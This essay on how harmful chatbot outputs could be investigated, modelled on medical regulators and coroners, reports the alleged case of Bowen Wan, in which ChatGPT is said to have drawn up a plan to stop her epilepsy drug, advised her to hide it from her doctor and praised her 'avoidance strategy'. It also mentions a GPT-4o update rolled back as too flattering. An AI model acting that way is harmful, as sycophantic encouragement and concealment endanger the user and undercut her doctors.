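# Investigating Harmful AI Outputs: What a Body Modeled on Professional Regulators Would Need

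## What it means to investigate a harmful AI output

An investigation of a harmful AI output examines one response from an AI system to find out what the system produced and why, whether the response hurt anyone, and what somebody should do about it. Medicine has long had similar inquiries into human error. When a patient dies after a doctor's mistake, a medical board can investigate the doctor, and a coroner (an official who inquires into unexplained deaths) can establish how the patient died. Either can press for changes. No body with comparable powers routinely investigates individual chatbot outputs, though people now ask chatbots many of the questions they would once have saved for a doctor.

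### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, which is a very large set of numbers, called "weights", and the code that uses them. Training sets the weights, as OpenAI explains in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. A computer works through a huge volume of text, repeatedly predicting the next word and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. A second phase, fine-tuning, adjusts them further so that the model responds the way its developer wants. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* compares the process to training a dog. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour out as rules, so an investigator can't open the program and find a faulty line that made a chatbot give bad advice.

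To answer a user, the model uses its weights to rank every word in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next in the text. (A guide on the website of the IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, explains this step.) The software picks one word, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This choice, called sampling, involves chance. OpenAI gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned" and could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The same question can therefore get different answers. The model might produce a harmful answer nearly every time or only once in ten thousand tries, and nobody can tell which from the answer alone.

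A model's context is the text it receives as input. It includes the user's latest message, the earlier messages in the conversation, and instructions that the company places before the conversation and the user doesn't see. It may also include documents or stored notes about the user. The weights stay the same from one message to the next while the context grows, so the same question is part of a different input three weeks into a conversation than it was at the start. After the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less effective over long interactions, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide*. An investigator who types only the last question from a long conversation into a new chat is therefore testing a different input from the one that produced the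 harmful output.

ChatGPT is an app through which people use OpenAI's models. The AI system is the model plus everything around it (hidden instructions, filters, memory, retrieved documents, tools), and a fault in any part can cause a harmful output. The organisation that trains the model is the developer, and the one that offers a system built on it is the deployer. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but a hospital or a bank that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model is only a deployer.

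The model behind a product also changes while the name stays the same. In late April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models, after concluding that the update had made the chatbot too agreeable and flattering, as Cara (2026) recounts in *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice*. People who used "GPT-4o" a week apart could have been using versions with different weights or settings, so an investigator can't identify the version from the name alone.

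### What an investigation can produce

Suppose a hospital patient dies after a nurse injects the wrong drug. If an inquiry establishes that the nurse took a certain vial from the shelf at nine o'clock and injected its contents, that is a finding of what happened. If it concludes that the drug killed the patient, and that the nurse mixed up two vials because their labels look alike, those are attributions of cause. Advising the manufacturer to change the label is a recommendation, and suspending the nurse's licence is a sanction.

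An investigation can yield one of these products without the others. An inquiry can recommend new labels when nobody deserves punishment, and a regulator can suspend a careless nurse whose mistake happened to hurt no one. The products also rest on different evidence. Records and witnesses establish the time of the injection, whereas the suspension depends on a judgement about the nurse.

Investigators can often establish exactly what a chatbot said from the chat log, but finding the cause is much harder. They can ask the model why it gave an answer, but its reply is newly sampled text, not a memory of what happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "single-incident causal analysis" for reconstructing one event from its technical, organisational and contextual factors. It describes a framework by Ezell and colleagues for AI agents,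 which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. The framework sorts possible causes into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as the tools available to the agent; and errors in handling the task, such as misreading a request. The reporting form of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, includes a question about whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, as well as categories for overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error. Most serious cases will involve several of these factors.

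### The death of Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who grew up in a village in China and had had epilepsy since youth. Around 2021 her medication began to fail, and she went on disability leave from Amazon with almost daily seizures. Doctors tried other drugs, and according to Cara, one of them, lamotrigine, eventually gave her sustained relief, though it sometimes made it hard for her to find words. She opened a ChatGPT account in early 2023, and by 2025 she was averaging more than 1,500 messages a week, The New York Times reported in *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Its reporters had access to all of her transcripts, more than 270,000 messages in English and Chinese.

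The transcripts show that in 2025 Wan asked ChatGPT about an antidepressant and used it to draft a request to her doctor for a change of treatment. The doctor told The New York Times that he had not known ChatGPT was involved. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) quotes ChatGPT's reply when Wan later asked about altering her dose without telling the doctor: "yes, you can absolutely do that". The reply went on to call this a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told The New York Times they had never heard.

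Amazon announced layoffs that November, and Wan lost her job. She needed new work within months to have a chance of staying in the United States, and she feared that the side effects of lamotrigine would spoil her interviews. In January 2026 she began asking ChatGPT about lowering her dose.

The core of her parents' lawsuit is what they allege happened next. They concede that ChatGPT at times told her to talk to her doctor, but allege that it then drew up a schedule for coming off the drug completely and repeatedly encouraged her to follow it. Before a doctor's appointment on 29 January, they allege, ChatGPT advised her not to mention the plan. They also allege that she declined a blood test that would have revealed the falling level of the drug, and that when she told ChatGPT, its reply praised her "very robust avoidance strategy".

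In early February, she told her father, Qun Wan, by phone that she was cutting back on the drug. He begged her to listen to the doctors. She then went silent for minutes, which he took to be a seizure. The New York Times reports that the next day she described the episode to ChatGPT and wondered whether it was perhaps not so serious. ChatGPT replied that she need not worry so much about her health. By 10 February she had stopped the drug and was reporting fatigue, trouble speaking and possible seizures. Her parents allege that ChatGPT attributed these symptoms to withdrawal.

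Wan died on or about 12 February, and a family friend found her body two days later. According to the complaint, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the King County medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the level of lamotrigine in her blood after death was well below the laboratory's stated range.

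Her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued several OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco County Superior Court on 27 October 2026. Their eight claims include negligence, product liability and wrongful death. They allege that OpenAI put engagement and growth ahead of safeguards, and that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They want damages and a court order changing how ChatGPT handles medical advice. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, including the central one that coming off the drug contributed to her death.

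In a short public response, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told The New York Times that it was an "incredibly heartbreaking situation" and that it involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The claim about availability is correct for ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January, the day of Wan's appointment, that it would retire GPT-4o from the app on 13 February, the day before the friend found her. It said that newer models had taken over GPT-4o's popular features and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It did not cite medical advice as a reason. Two dated versions of GPT-4o remain open to paying software developers until 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's published schedule, but they may not match the version Wan was using.

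### What an investigator would have to ask

Someone looking into this death with full powers would face at least these questions:

- What did the whole exchange consist of? The public has seen a few lines out of 270,000 messages, some of them in translation, and the surrounding text could make those lines look better or worse.
- Which model version wrote each reply? The parents name GPT-4o, and Cara calls it the model Wan "largely" used, which leaves room for others.
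- What else was in the context? The hidden instructions matter here, and so does anything ChatGPT had stored from the antidepressant conversations of 2025.
- Was the advice typical of the model or a rare draw? The alleged encouragement went on for weeks, so a single piece of bad luck is a poor explanation. But once a plan is in the context, later replies tend to build on it, and thirty encouraging messages are not thirty independent signs of a bad model.
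- Did any filter or employee at OpenAI notice the conversation, and if so, what did they do?
- Did coming off the drug kill her? The US Food and Drug Administration's label for lamotrigine warns that stopping abruptly may bring on more frequent seizures. On the other hand, people with epilepsy also die suddenly while taking their medication.
- Would she have done it without ChatGPT? Her father knew that she had sometimes changed her medication on her own before, and she told him that doctors did not care how the side effects affected her life. Against that, an investigator would have to weigh the schedule, the advice to hide it and the reassurance when symptoms came.
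- Could her doctors have stepped in? They could hardly act on what they did not know. If ChatGPT did advise the concealment, that failure is partly its product.
- What did OpenAI know by January 2026? It had already rolled back one overly agreeable update, and it had acknowledged that safeguards weaken in long conversations.
- Would the current models do the same? When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, it moved users' existing conversations to newer models by default, as it explains in OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A user partway through a similar plan could have carried on with a different model and the same history.

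The transcripts answer much of the first question, which is why the newspaper could reconstruct so much. They don't contain the hidden instructions or the filter records, and nobody can rerun a model from a transcript, so an investigator needs OpenAI's help with all three.

### Who looks into such cases now

Public incident databases come closest to a general register of harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's monitor collects reports of harm from reputable news media, while the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC also accept reports from the public. The AI Incident Database runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions. Its working definition covers an "alleged" harm, so an event can enter the database before anyone has established that the AI system was at fault. This is sensible for a register meant to have wide coverage, but editors who work from press reports can't demand a company's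 logs. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk, so someone still has to work out the causes.

Courts can compel evidence, and Cara counts dozens of suits against OpenAI and other companies over deaths and other dangerous situations. One of them, over a young man's fatal overdose, also accuses ChatGPT of practicing medicine without a license, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. The Wan suit joins a set of product-liability cases over ChatGPT that the San Francisco court grouped in February 2026. But a court takes up a case only when somebody sues, and it decides whether the defendant is liable to that person. If the parties settle, the public may never learn what the evidence showed. Raine's parents asked for quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor, Law Commentary reports,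 which is more or less asking a judge to set up a small regulator for one company.

The companies have the logs, the weights and the people who understand them, all of which an investigator would need. They can also act quickly, as OpenAI did with its rollback in April 2025. Some laws now require them to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. But a company that investigates its own product largely decides which failures to pursue and how much to publish, and it does so with lawsuits pending. It also fails to detect some problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Users who follow bad advice and are content with it don't report it.

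The King County medical examiner investigated Wan's death and identified a medical cause. No standing body has the job of investigating ChatGPT's replies to her. Such a body would obtain the full record and the model version, work out why ChatGPT produced those replies, and tell OpenAI and the public what it found.

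## How medical boards and other professional regulators judge an individual's error

Suppose a family doctor in Britain tells a patient with epilepsy, over the phone, to immediately stop taking lamotrigine, the drug Bowen Wan was taking. The doctor arranges no follow-up, and ten days later the patient has a prolonged seizure and dies. The patient's daughter can complain to the General Medical Council (GMC), which keeps the UK's register of doctors. The GMC can investigate and send the case to a tribunal, which can end the doctor's career.

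The GMC and the tribunal have to decide whether the doctor is fit to practise now. The daughter will probably want to know whether the advice killed her parent, but that is a separate question. The GMC's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026) defines fitness to practise as the ability to work safely and maintain public confidence in the profession. Lawyers call a doctor who falls short of this "impaired".

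### From the complaint to the case examiners

GMC staff first triage the complaint by considering how serious it is, whether it bears on the doctor's fitness to practise, and whether the doctor's employer could deal with it better. They don't tell the doctor at this stage. The law allows them to investigate on only six grounds, which the GMC (2025) lists in its guidance for the senior doctors who make referrals: misconduct, deficient performance, a criminal conviction or caution, ill health, poor English, and a finding of impairment by another regulator. The phone call might count as misconduct if it was bad enough on its own, or as deficient performance if it was one of many poor decisions. If more than five years have passed since the most recent events, the GMC investigates only when it is in the public interest.

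When the complaint leaves too much unclear, staff can make a provisional enquiry before deciding whether to go further. They might get the record of the call and ask the doctor for an explanation. The GMC tested this approach in a two-year pilot on "single clinical incidents", meaning one instance of treatment to one patient. It reported that it considered 309 such cases and closed 202 without a full investigation. Staff checked whether the doctor understood what had gone wrong and had taken steps to prevent a repeat. The phone call would count as a single clinical incident, but the death might still lead the GMC to open a full investigation.

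If the doctor seems too dangerous to practise freely until the case is decided, the GMC can ask an interim orders tribunal to restrict or suspend the doctor. This tribunal assesses risk without deciding whether the allegations are true. In 2025, interim tribunals imposed conditions on 229 doctors and suspended 55. The GMC can also delay its own investigation while a coroner or the police investigate the same death.

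In a full investigation, GMC staff collect medical records and witness statements. The Medical Act 1983 lets them require a hospital or another doctor to hand over relevant documents, and a court can enforce the demand. GMC staff also commission a report from an independent expert, normally a doctor who does the same kind of work as the doctor under investigation.

The expert compares what the doctor did with the standard of care, meaning the care a reasonably competent doctor in the same role would have given in the same circumstances. In this example, a family doctor would explain what a competent colleague would have done with the information available during the call, perhaps asking about past seizures, planning a gradual reduction or ringing the patient's neurologist. GMC experts usually distinguish care that fell "below" the expected standard from care that fell "seriously below" it.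 The expert cannot tell which it was from the patient's death alone, because patients can die despite careful treatment or survive careless treatment.

English courts use a related test when patients sue for negligence. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. Under *Bolitho* (1997), a judge can reject the experts' view if it doesn't stand up to logical analysis. A patient who sues must also prove that the bad care caused the injury, but the GMC doesn't need to, since a doctor can commit misconduct without hurting anyone.

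After gathering evidence, the GMC sends it to the doctor with the formal allegations. According to MDDUS, an organisation that defends doctors, the doctor can dispute the allegations and submit evidence of what they have learned since. Two case examiners, one a doctor and one not, then read the file and consider whether there is a realistic prospect that a tribunal would find the doctor currently impaired. They can close the case, give advice, issue a warning, agree restrictions with the doctor ("undertakings") or refer the case to a tribunal.

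### The tribunal and its sanctions

The Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service runs hearings for the General Medical Council (GMC), but its tribunals decide cases independently. The GMC presents the case against the doctor, who can call witnesses and challenge the GMC's witnesses. The tribunal works in three stages. It first decides what happened, on the balance of probabilities. It then decides whether those facts amount to misconduct or another legal ground for impairment, and whether the doctor's fitness to practise is currently impaired. If the doctor's fitness is impaired, the tribunal chooses a sanction.

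Lawyers disagree about how bad a single mistake must be to count as misconduct. The tribunals' latest guidance says misconduct can include a single clinical act that is "serious". In a dialogue between two barristers about the guidance (Gillespie and Rich, 2025), Rich points out that an earlier court decision used the phrase "particularly grave", and that other decisions mostly prevent tribunals from adding up several lesser failings until they look serious. Gillespie doubts that "serious" and "particularly grave" differ much, but accepts that the law on adding up failings is more nuanced than the guidance. The wording could affect whether a doctor who gave bad advice once is found to have committed misconduct.

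A tribunal that finds impairment can choose among the following:

- No action, which is rare.
- Conditions, such as supervision, retraining or a ban on certain work.
- Suspension from the register for up to twelve months, which a later tribunal can extend.
- Erasure, or "striking off", which removes the doctor from the register.

It can issue a warning only if it finds no impairment. A warning doesn't restrict the doctor's work.

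Until November 2025, tribunals started with the mildest sanction and moved up only when they had ruled it out. They now start from a band, a range of sanctions set for the type of case and its level of risk. Wiltshire, Anderson and Slack (2025), in *Sanctions overhaul for doctors*, explain that the guidance covers eight types of case, including clinical concerns, dishonesty and sexual misconduct, each with three levels of risk. For sexual misconduct, the sanctions run from a suspension of up to six months at the lower level to erasure at the higher one. Tribunals can depart from the bands if they explain why. If the doctor in the example had rewritten the note of the call to hide the advice, the tribunal would have to consider the bands for both dishonesty and clinical concerns, and the dishonesty could easily do the doctor more damage than the original mistake.

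The doctor can appeal to the courts. So can the GMC, if it thinks the decision fails to protect the public.

### Why one mistake often brings no sanction

The GMC describes its role as protecting the public, not resolving individual complaints or punishing doctors "for past mistakes". Its *Decision making principles in fitness to practise (Doctors)* (2023) instructs staff to assess the risk the doctor poses at the time of the decision, not at the time of the event. If the doctor has successfully dealt with the problem, the GMC is unlikely to act on patient protection grounds alone, even if the mistake harmed someone.

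In *Cohen v GMC* (2008), a panel had found that an anaesthetist's poor care of one patient was misconduct and that his fitness to practise was impaired. The High Court overturned the finding of impairment. The judge held that a panel must ask whether the failing is easy to put right, whether the doctor has put it right, and whether it is highly unlikely to happen again. Guidance from the tribunal service for paramedics, physiotherapists and several other professions includes a similar question (HCPTS, 2025).

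So the doctor in the example would do well to admit the error, take a course on epilepsy drugs, and produce an audit showing that later prescriptions were safe. If the doctor instead insists that stopping the drug at once was fine, the GMC has good reason to expect the doctor to give the next patient the same advice. The GMC's *How we assess and respond to fitness to practise concerns* also lists workload and workplace culture among the circumstances the GMC considers. A doctor taking forty calls that morning may have made a mistake they would not make in a normal week.

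*The good, the bad and the dishonest doctor (2011)*, a study of a year of GMC decisions, calls this approach "redemptive" and finds significant benefits for doctors and patients. The approach makes sense for errors of knowledge or technique, which training can often correct, but it can look odd when the conduct is worse. In 2025, a tribunal considered the case of a consultant anaesthetist who had left an anaesthetised patient to have sex with a nurse. It found that he was unlikely to do so again and that his fitness to practise was not impaired. The GMC appealed and lost, as his lawyers recount in Chambers' *GMC v Anjum*. They also stress the value of involving specialist lawyers from the outset, which raises the possibility that some evidence of a doctor's insight reflects good legal advice.

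As well as considering future risk, the General Medical Council must protect public confidence in doctors and uphold professional standards. Retraining cannot satisfy those aims when the conduct is serious enough, so a doctor who poses almost no danger to patients can still lose the right to work.

### How many complaints lead to a sanction

The UK's General Medical Council made triage decisions on 13,465 complaints in 2025, up 25% from 2024, the biggest annual increase in 20 years. It doesn't fully understand why the number rose. Members of the public made 80% of the complaints, and employers made only 190.

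| Stage in 2025 | Decisions | Outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 13,465 | 12,146 closed; 291 passed to the employer and closed; 997 investigated; 31 still pending |
| Case examiners | 679 | 309 no action; 16 advice; 110 warnings; 60 undertakings; 184 sent to a tribunal |
| Tribunals | 160 | 48 erased; 68 suspended; 7 given conditions; 1 impaired but no action; 34 not impaired, of whom 11 received warnings; 2 left the register voluntarily |

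The rows count decisions made during the year, so they don't follow one group of complaints from start to finish. Still, tribunals suspended or erased about one doctor for every 116 complaints the GMC triaged. Nearly three quarters of the cases that did reach a tribunal ended in suspension or erasure.

Few of those cases resemble the phone call. Around nine in ten tribunal hearings in 2025 involved alleged misconduct, a criminal conviction or both. The MPTS recorded 270 types of allegation across the 160 hearings, of which 27.4% concerned dishonesty and 17.8% sexual misconduct, according to RCS England, the surgeons' college. The regulator was set up to catch dangerous doctors, but much of its tribunal time goes to doctors accused of lying or abusing their position. Most cases about honest mistakes end earlier, at the hospital, at triage or with the case examiners.

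The process is slow. The median time from referral to final hearing was 95 weeks, nearly two years, in the latest figures from the *General Medical Council Monitoring report 2024/25*. The report is by the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees ten regulators of health and care workers in the UK. The median had fallen from 134 weeks in late 2022, but 180 cases had been open for three years or more.

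### American medical boards and English solicitors

In the United States, each state licenses its own doctors through a medical board. The Arizona Medical Board's *FY25 Annual Report* (2025) describes the board's job much as the GMC would, as making sure doctors meet high standards of competence and conduct. Staff first check that a complaint concerns a doctor the board licenses and conduct it has authority over. They can then subpoena medical records and ask a doctor in the same field to review the care.

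Many cases end in a consent order. The board and the doctor negotiate a sanction, such as a course, a period of probation or the loss of the licence, and the doctor accepts it without a full hearing. If they can't agree, the board can bring formal charges, often before an administrative judge. Consent orders save time, but the public may learn less about what happened because nobody tests the evidence at a public hearing. British regulators use something similar, which the Professional Standards Authority's *Using accepted outcomes in fitness to practise* calls an "accepted outcome".

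In the United States, a doctor who loses a licence in one state can try to start again in another, a problem that Britain mostly avoids. Congress passed a law in 1986 to create the National Practitioner Data Bank, which opened in 1990. Boards report their sanctions to it, hospitals report when they restrict a doctor for more than 30 days, and insurers report payments for malpractice. Hospitals must check it when a doctor applies to work there and every two years afterwards, but patients can't use it to look up their own doctor.

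In October 2025 it emerged that some doctors restricted abroad were practising without restriction in the UK. The Professional Standards Authority reports that the GMC was notified of 92 cases and had not known about 27 of them. Nearly all of these doctors were already registered in both countries when the foreign regulator acted, and the GMC was relying on the doctors or the other regulator to tell it.

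Discipline works differently for solicitors in England and Wales. The Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates them and can punish lesser breaches itself, but it sends serious cases to a separate tribunal set up under a 1974 Act. These referrals are the tribunal's main source of work, according to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Key Performance Measurements Report 2025* (2026). The tribunal decides whether a solicitor committed misconduct and how serious it was, with no separate stage for deciding whether the solicitor is currently impaired. It can also impose fines, which can punish or deter but don't remedy incompetence. The doctors' tribunals lack this power.

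### Does discipline protect patients?

Striking off a dangerous doctor protects that doctor's future patients, unless the doctor finds work somewhere the ban doesn't apply. It is much harder to tell whether the whole system makes patients safer, because researchers can't assign doctors to discipline at random and have to rely on records and surveys.

A doctor's chance of being disciplined seems to depend heavily on the state. *Variations by state in physician disciplinary actions by US medical licensure boards* (Harris and Byhoff, 2017) used reports to the Data Bank from 2010 to 2014 and found a nearly fourfold difference between states in the annual rate of disciplinary action per doctor. It seems unlikely that doctors in one state are four times as bad as doctors in another, so differences between boards probably account for much of the gap. The study can't show which boards discipline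 doctors appropriately, because a low rate might mean good doctors or a lax board.

A small number of doctors account for a large share of complaints and malpractice claims. In *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints*, Bismark and colleagues (2013) examined 18,907 complaints that Australian patients had made over 11 years. Three per cent of the country's doctors accounted for 49% of the complaints, and the more complaints a doctor had already received, the sooner another was likely to follow. In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, Studdert and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern in American malpractice payments from 2005 to 2014, with about 1% of doctors accounting for 32% of paid claims. Differences in claim rates between specialties explain part of the pattern but not all of it. Regulators therefore have a strong reason to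 keep every complaint on file, including the ones they close, because a doctor's tenth complaint may reveal much more about the doctor than the first, even if it is no more serious.

Discipline doesn't reliably prevent further problems. In *Sanctions and Recidivism*, Grant and Alfred (2007) followed doctors in the records of American boards and found that those sanctioned once were far more likely than their colleagues to be sanctioned again. The sanctioned doctors might have done even worse without discipline, but the finding makes it hard to treat a completed course or a period of probation as proof that a doctor is safe.

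Critics also accuse tribunals of leniency. Dixon and colleagues reviewed 222 new MPTS cases from August 2023 to August 2024 for the Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Bulletin*. According to Solicitor News, they identified 46 doctors with proven sexual misconduct, and in 11 of those cases the tribunal suspended the doctor although the GMC had asked for erasure. The review measures disagreement between the GMC and the tribunals, not whether the 11 doctors went on to hurt anyone. Court appeals provide similar evidence. The Professional Standards Authority's *Appealing fitness to practise decisions* reports that the Authority won 26 of the 28 appeals resolved in 2024/25 against decisions by panels at the regulators it oversees. The Authority picks the cases it thinks are wrong, so this is weak evidence about the typical decision, but it shows that panels sometimes get serious cases wrong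 and that an outside check can fix them.

Opening fewer investigations may do little harm. In 2016, after the GMC became more selective about what it pursued, it opened 1,428 investigations, down from 2,240 a year earlier, even though complaints had risen, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. Suspensions barely changed, from 94 to 93, but this is weak evidence that the extra investigations had been pointless, because cases take so long that many of the 2016 suspensions must have come from investigations that began earlier. Suspensions and erasures in later years are a better guide, and they have not collapsed. The tribunals imposed 116 in 2025, the year after the GMC opened only 906 investigations.

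Investigations can seriously harm the doctors involved. Horsfall (2014), in a review for the GMC, counted 114 doctors who died between 2005 and 2013 while under investigation, 28 of them by suicide or suspected suicide. Many doctors under investigation are already ill, and some have addictions, so the count can't show how many of these deaths the process caused. *The impact of complaints procedures on the welfare, health and clinical practise of 7926 doctors in the UK* (Bourne and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey about complaints of all kinds. Among doctors the GMC had dealt with, 26.3% reported moderate or severe depression, compared with 9.5% of doctors with no complaints. Only 8% of invited doctors completed the survey, and the unhappiest may have been more likely to respond. In a 2023 survey of 197 doctors whom the GMC had investigated, 31% reported suicidal thoughts, according to the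 law firm Keystone Law.

This fear may also harm patients. In Bourne's survey, more than 80% of doctors reported "hedging", such as ordering unnecessary tests or referring patients too readily, and nearly half reported avoiding difficult patients or procedures. A system that removes a few dangerous doctors could make many others practise worse, and nobody has measured both effects well enough to say which is larger.

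Tribunal outcomes also raise a question of fairness. Black doctors make up 7.3% of the UK register but 13.8% of tribunal outcomes, and men make up about half of the register but 77% of outcomes. The GMC warns that these raw figures don't account for the type of complaint or who made it, so they can't show bias on their own. But any regulator that relies on other people to report errors will inherit some of their prejudices.

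### The Bawa-Garba case

Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, arrived at Leicester Royal Infirmary on 18 February 2011 with vomiting, diarrhoea and trouble breathing. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a senior trainee in paediatrics who had recently returned from maternity leave, took charge of his care. She concluded that he had a stomach infection and dehydration, and gave him fluids. But he had pneumonia, which had led to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and he died that evening.

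Bawa-Garba made several mistakes. An early blood test was badly abnormal, which should have made her suspect sepsis. A chest X-ray was ready around midday, but she didn't look at it until about 3 p.m., when she prescribed antibiotics. She told her consultant about the blood results later that afternoon but didn't ask him to examine Jack. She left Jack's usual heart drug, enalapril, off his chart but didn't make clear to his mother that he shouldn't have it, and he received a dose that evening. When his heart stopped, she confused him with a child who had a do-not-resuscitate order and briefly halted the attempt to revive him. The prosecution accepted that this last error made no difference to the outcome.

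The hospital had also failed in many ways that day. Its computer system was down for hours, which delayed test results and disabled the alerts that would have highlighted abnormal ones. Another senior trainee was away, so Bawa-Garba was covering several areas at once. The consultant responsible for the ward was teaching in another town and arrived only in the afternoon. Nurses didn't monitor Jack closely enough. The hospital's own investigation found no single root cause and recommended a long list of changes.

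In November 2015 a jury convicted Bawa-Garba of manslaughter by gross negligence, which requires conduct far worse than an ordinary mistake. The jury had heard about the problems at the hospital and still found her guilty. The judge gave her a suspended two-year prison sentence.

In June 2017 a medical tribunal suspended her for twelve months. It found her fitness to practise impaired because of the conviction's effect on public confidence, but thought she was unlikely to endanger another patient. She had worked for years after Jack's death without further concerns. The tribunal also took account of the hospital's failures. The GMC appealed, seeking to have her struck off. The High Court did so in January 2018, reasoning that the tribunal should not have treated her as less to blame than the jury had.

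Thousands of doctors protested. Many had worked understaffed shifts with broken computers and could imagine being in her place. In August 2018 the Court of Appeal restored the suspension. It held that the jury had to decide whether she was guilty on the basis of what she had done, while the tribunal had to decide what would protect the public in future. No rule required erasure after a manslaughter conviction, and the tribunal could consider the hospital's failures without disputing the verdict. A later tribunal let her return to work under conditions.

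I-shaped lines of blame, from one act to one person, don't fit these facts well.

A better doctor might have caught the sepsis, and so might a consultant on the ward or a working computer system. No one can say exactly how much each failure contributed. The tribunal could consider the hospital's failures when it chose a sanction for Bawa-Garba, but it had power only over the doctor and could not make the hospital repair its computers or hire more staff. The next trainee might have faced the same conditions whatever the tribunal decided.

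The case also damaged trust in the GMC. In 2018, a government-commissioned review led by Norman Williams, a former president of the Royal College of Surgeons of England, recommended that the GMC lose its right to appeal against tribunal decisions. The GMC still has that right and reports that it had ten appeals under way during 2025.

### The powers behind the process

Despite its faults, this system has four powers that let it take a grieving daughter's complaint and reach a binding decision about a doctor who does not want to cooperate.

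The regulator keeps a register in which each entry belongs to one identifiable person. It can look up that person's earlier complaints and sanctions even after they change hospitals. But a complete history depends on information from elsewhere, and the GMC had missed restrictions imposed abroad on 27 doctors.

A medical regulator can compel people to hand over records, and these usually exist because doctors have to keep notes as part of their work. The notes aren't always reliable, though. The judgment in a 2024 High Court case, *Patricia Rogers, R (on the application of) v The General Medical Council* (National Archives), describes changes that someone made to clinical records after the event, which then appeared to be part of the original. An investigator therefore needs the history of a record as well as its latest version.

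A medical board can call on expert peers. A family doctor can explain what a competent family doctor would have done because thousands of people do the same job under similar conditions and broadly agree on how to do it. A basic feature of regulated professions, according to *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023), is that professionals have to justify their decisions to experts in their own field, not to lay people. The paper proposes creating a similar profession for the people who approve AI systems.

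Finally, the regulator controls the right to work. A doctor who ignores the GMC's letters or stays away from the hearing can still lose their registration, because the tribunal can go ahead without them. A hospital then can't employ them as a doctor, and falsely claiming to be registered is a crime.

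## How coroners establish facts and ask for changes

In the lamotrigine example, the GMC could end the doctor's career without deciding whether the phone call caused the patient's death. A coroner would have to find out how the patient died but would have no power over the doctor's career.

Coroners in England and Wales are judges who investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths, as well as deaths in custody. About 569,000 people died there in 2024. Doctors, police officers and others referred about 175,000 of those deaths to coroners, who held some 36,600 inquests, which are public hearings into how someone died. An inquest took 31.3 weeks on average in 2025 (*Coroners statistics 2025 England and Wales*), much less time than a typical GMC case.

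### Four questions and no blame

An inquest must establish who died, and when, where and how. The first three are usually easy to establish. "How" normally means "by what means", as Alexia Durran, the Chief Coroner, explains in a letter about a *Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2025). In the lamotrigine example, the coroner might find that the patient died in a prolonged seizure after abruptly stopping the drug on a doctor's advice. If the state may have failed to protect someone's life, as when a prisoner dies, human rights law widens "how" to include the circumstances surrounding the death.

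Coroners decide on the balance of probabilities, as the doctors' tribunals do. A small number of inquests have a jury. The conclusion can be a short label, such as "accident" or "suicide", or a narrative of a few sentences.

The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 bars any conclusion that appears to decide civil liability or a named person's criminal liability. At the inquest into the death of Lucy-Anne Dyson, the subject of Durran's letter, the jury concluded that she died in a brutal attack and that the killing was unlawful, but it could not say who attacked her. When the Education Secretary, Bridget Phillipson, criticised the wording of the coroner's report, Durran replied that only criminal courts make such findings and that ministers should not criticise judges' decisions.

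The bar covers only the conclusion, so the facts can still embarrass people. For example, if a coroner finds that a patient died after following a doctor's advice, the family's lawyer may see grounds for a claim.

### How coroners get evidence

Schedule 5 to the 2009 Act lets a coroner require people to hand over documents, write a statement or give evidence in person. Witnesses can refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. Coroners normally try to get documents by agreement first, according to the Chief Coroner's *Guidance No. 46 Obtaining information regarding the use of online services* (2025). They also rely heavily on what the police have already collected, which can leave large gaps in the evidence.

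The coroner decides how far to investigate and which evidence is relevant. The dead person's relatives, and people or organisations whose conduct is in question, can take part as "interested persons" and question witnesses.

### Prevention reports

If an investigation reveals a risk that other people will die, the coroner must send a report to a person or organisation that may have the power to reduce the risk, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* explains. The recipient must reply within 56 days, describing what they have done or will do, with a timetable, or explaining why they propose to do nothing. The Chief Coroner publishes most reports and replies online.

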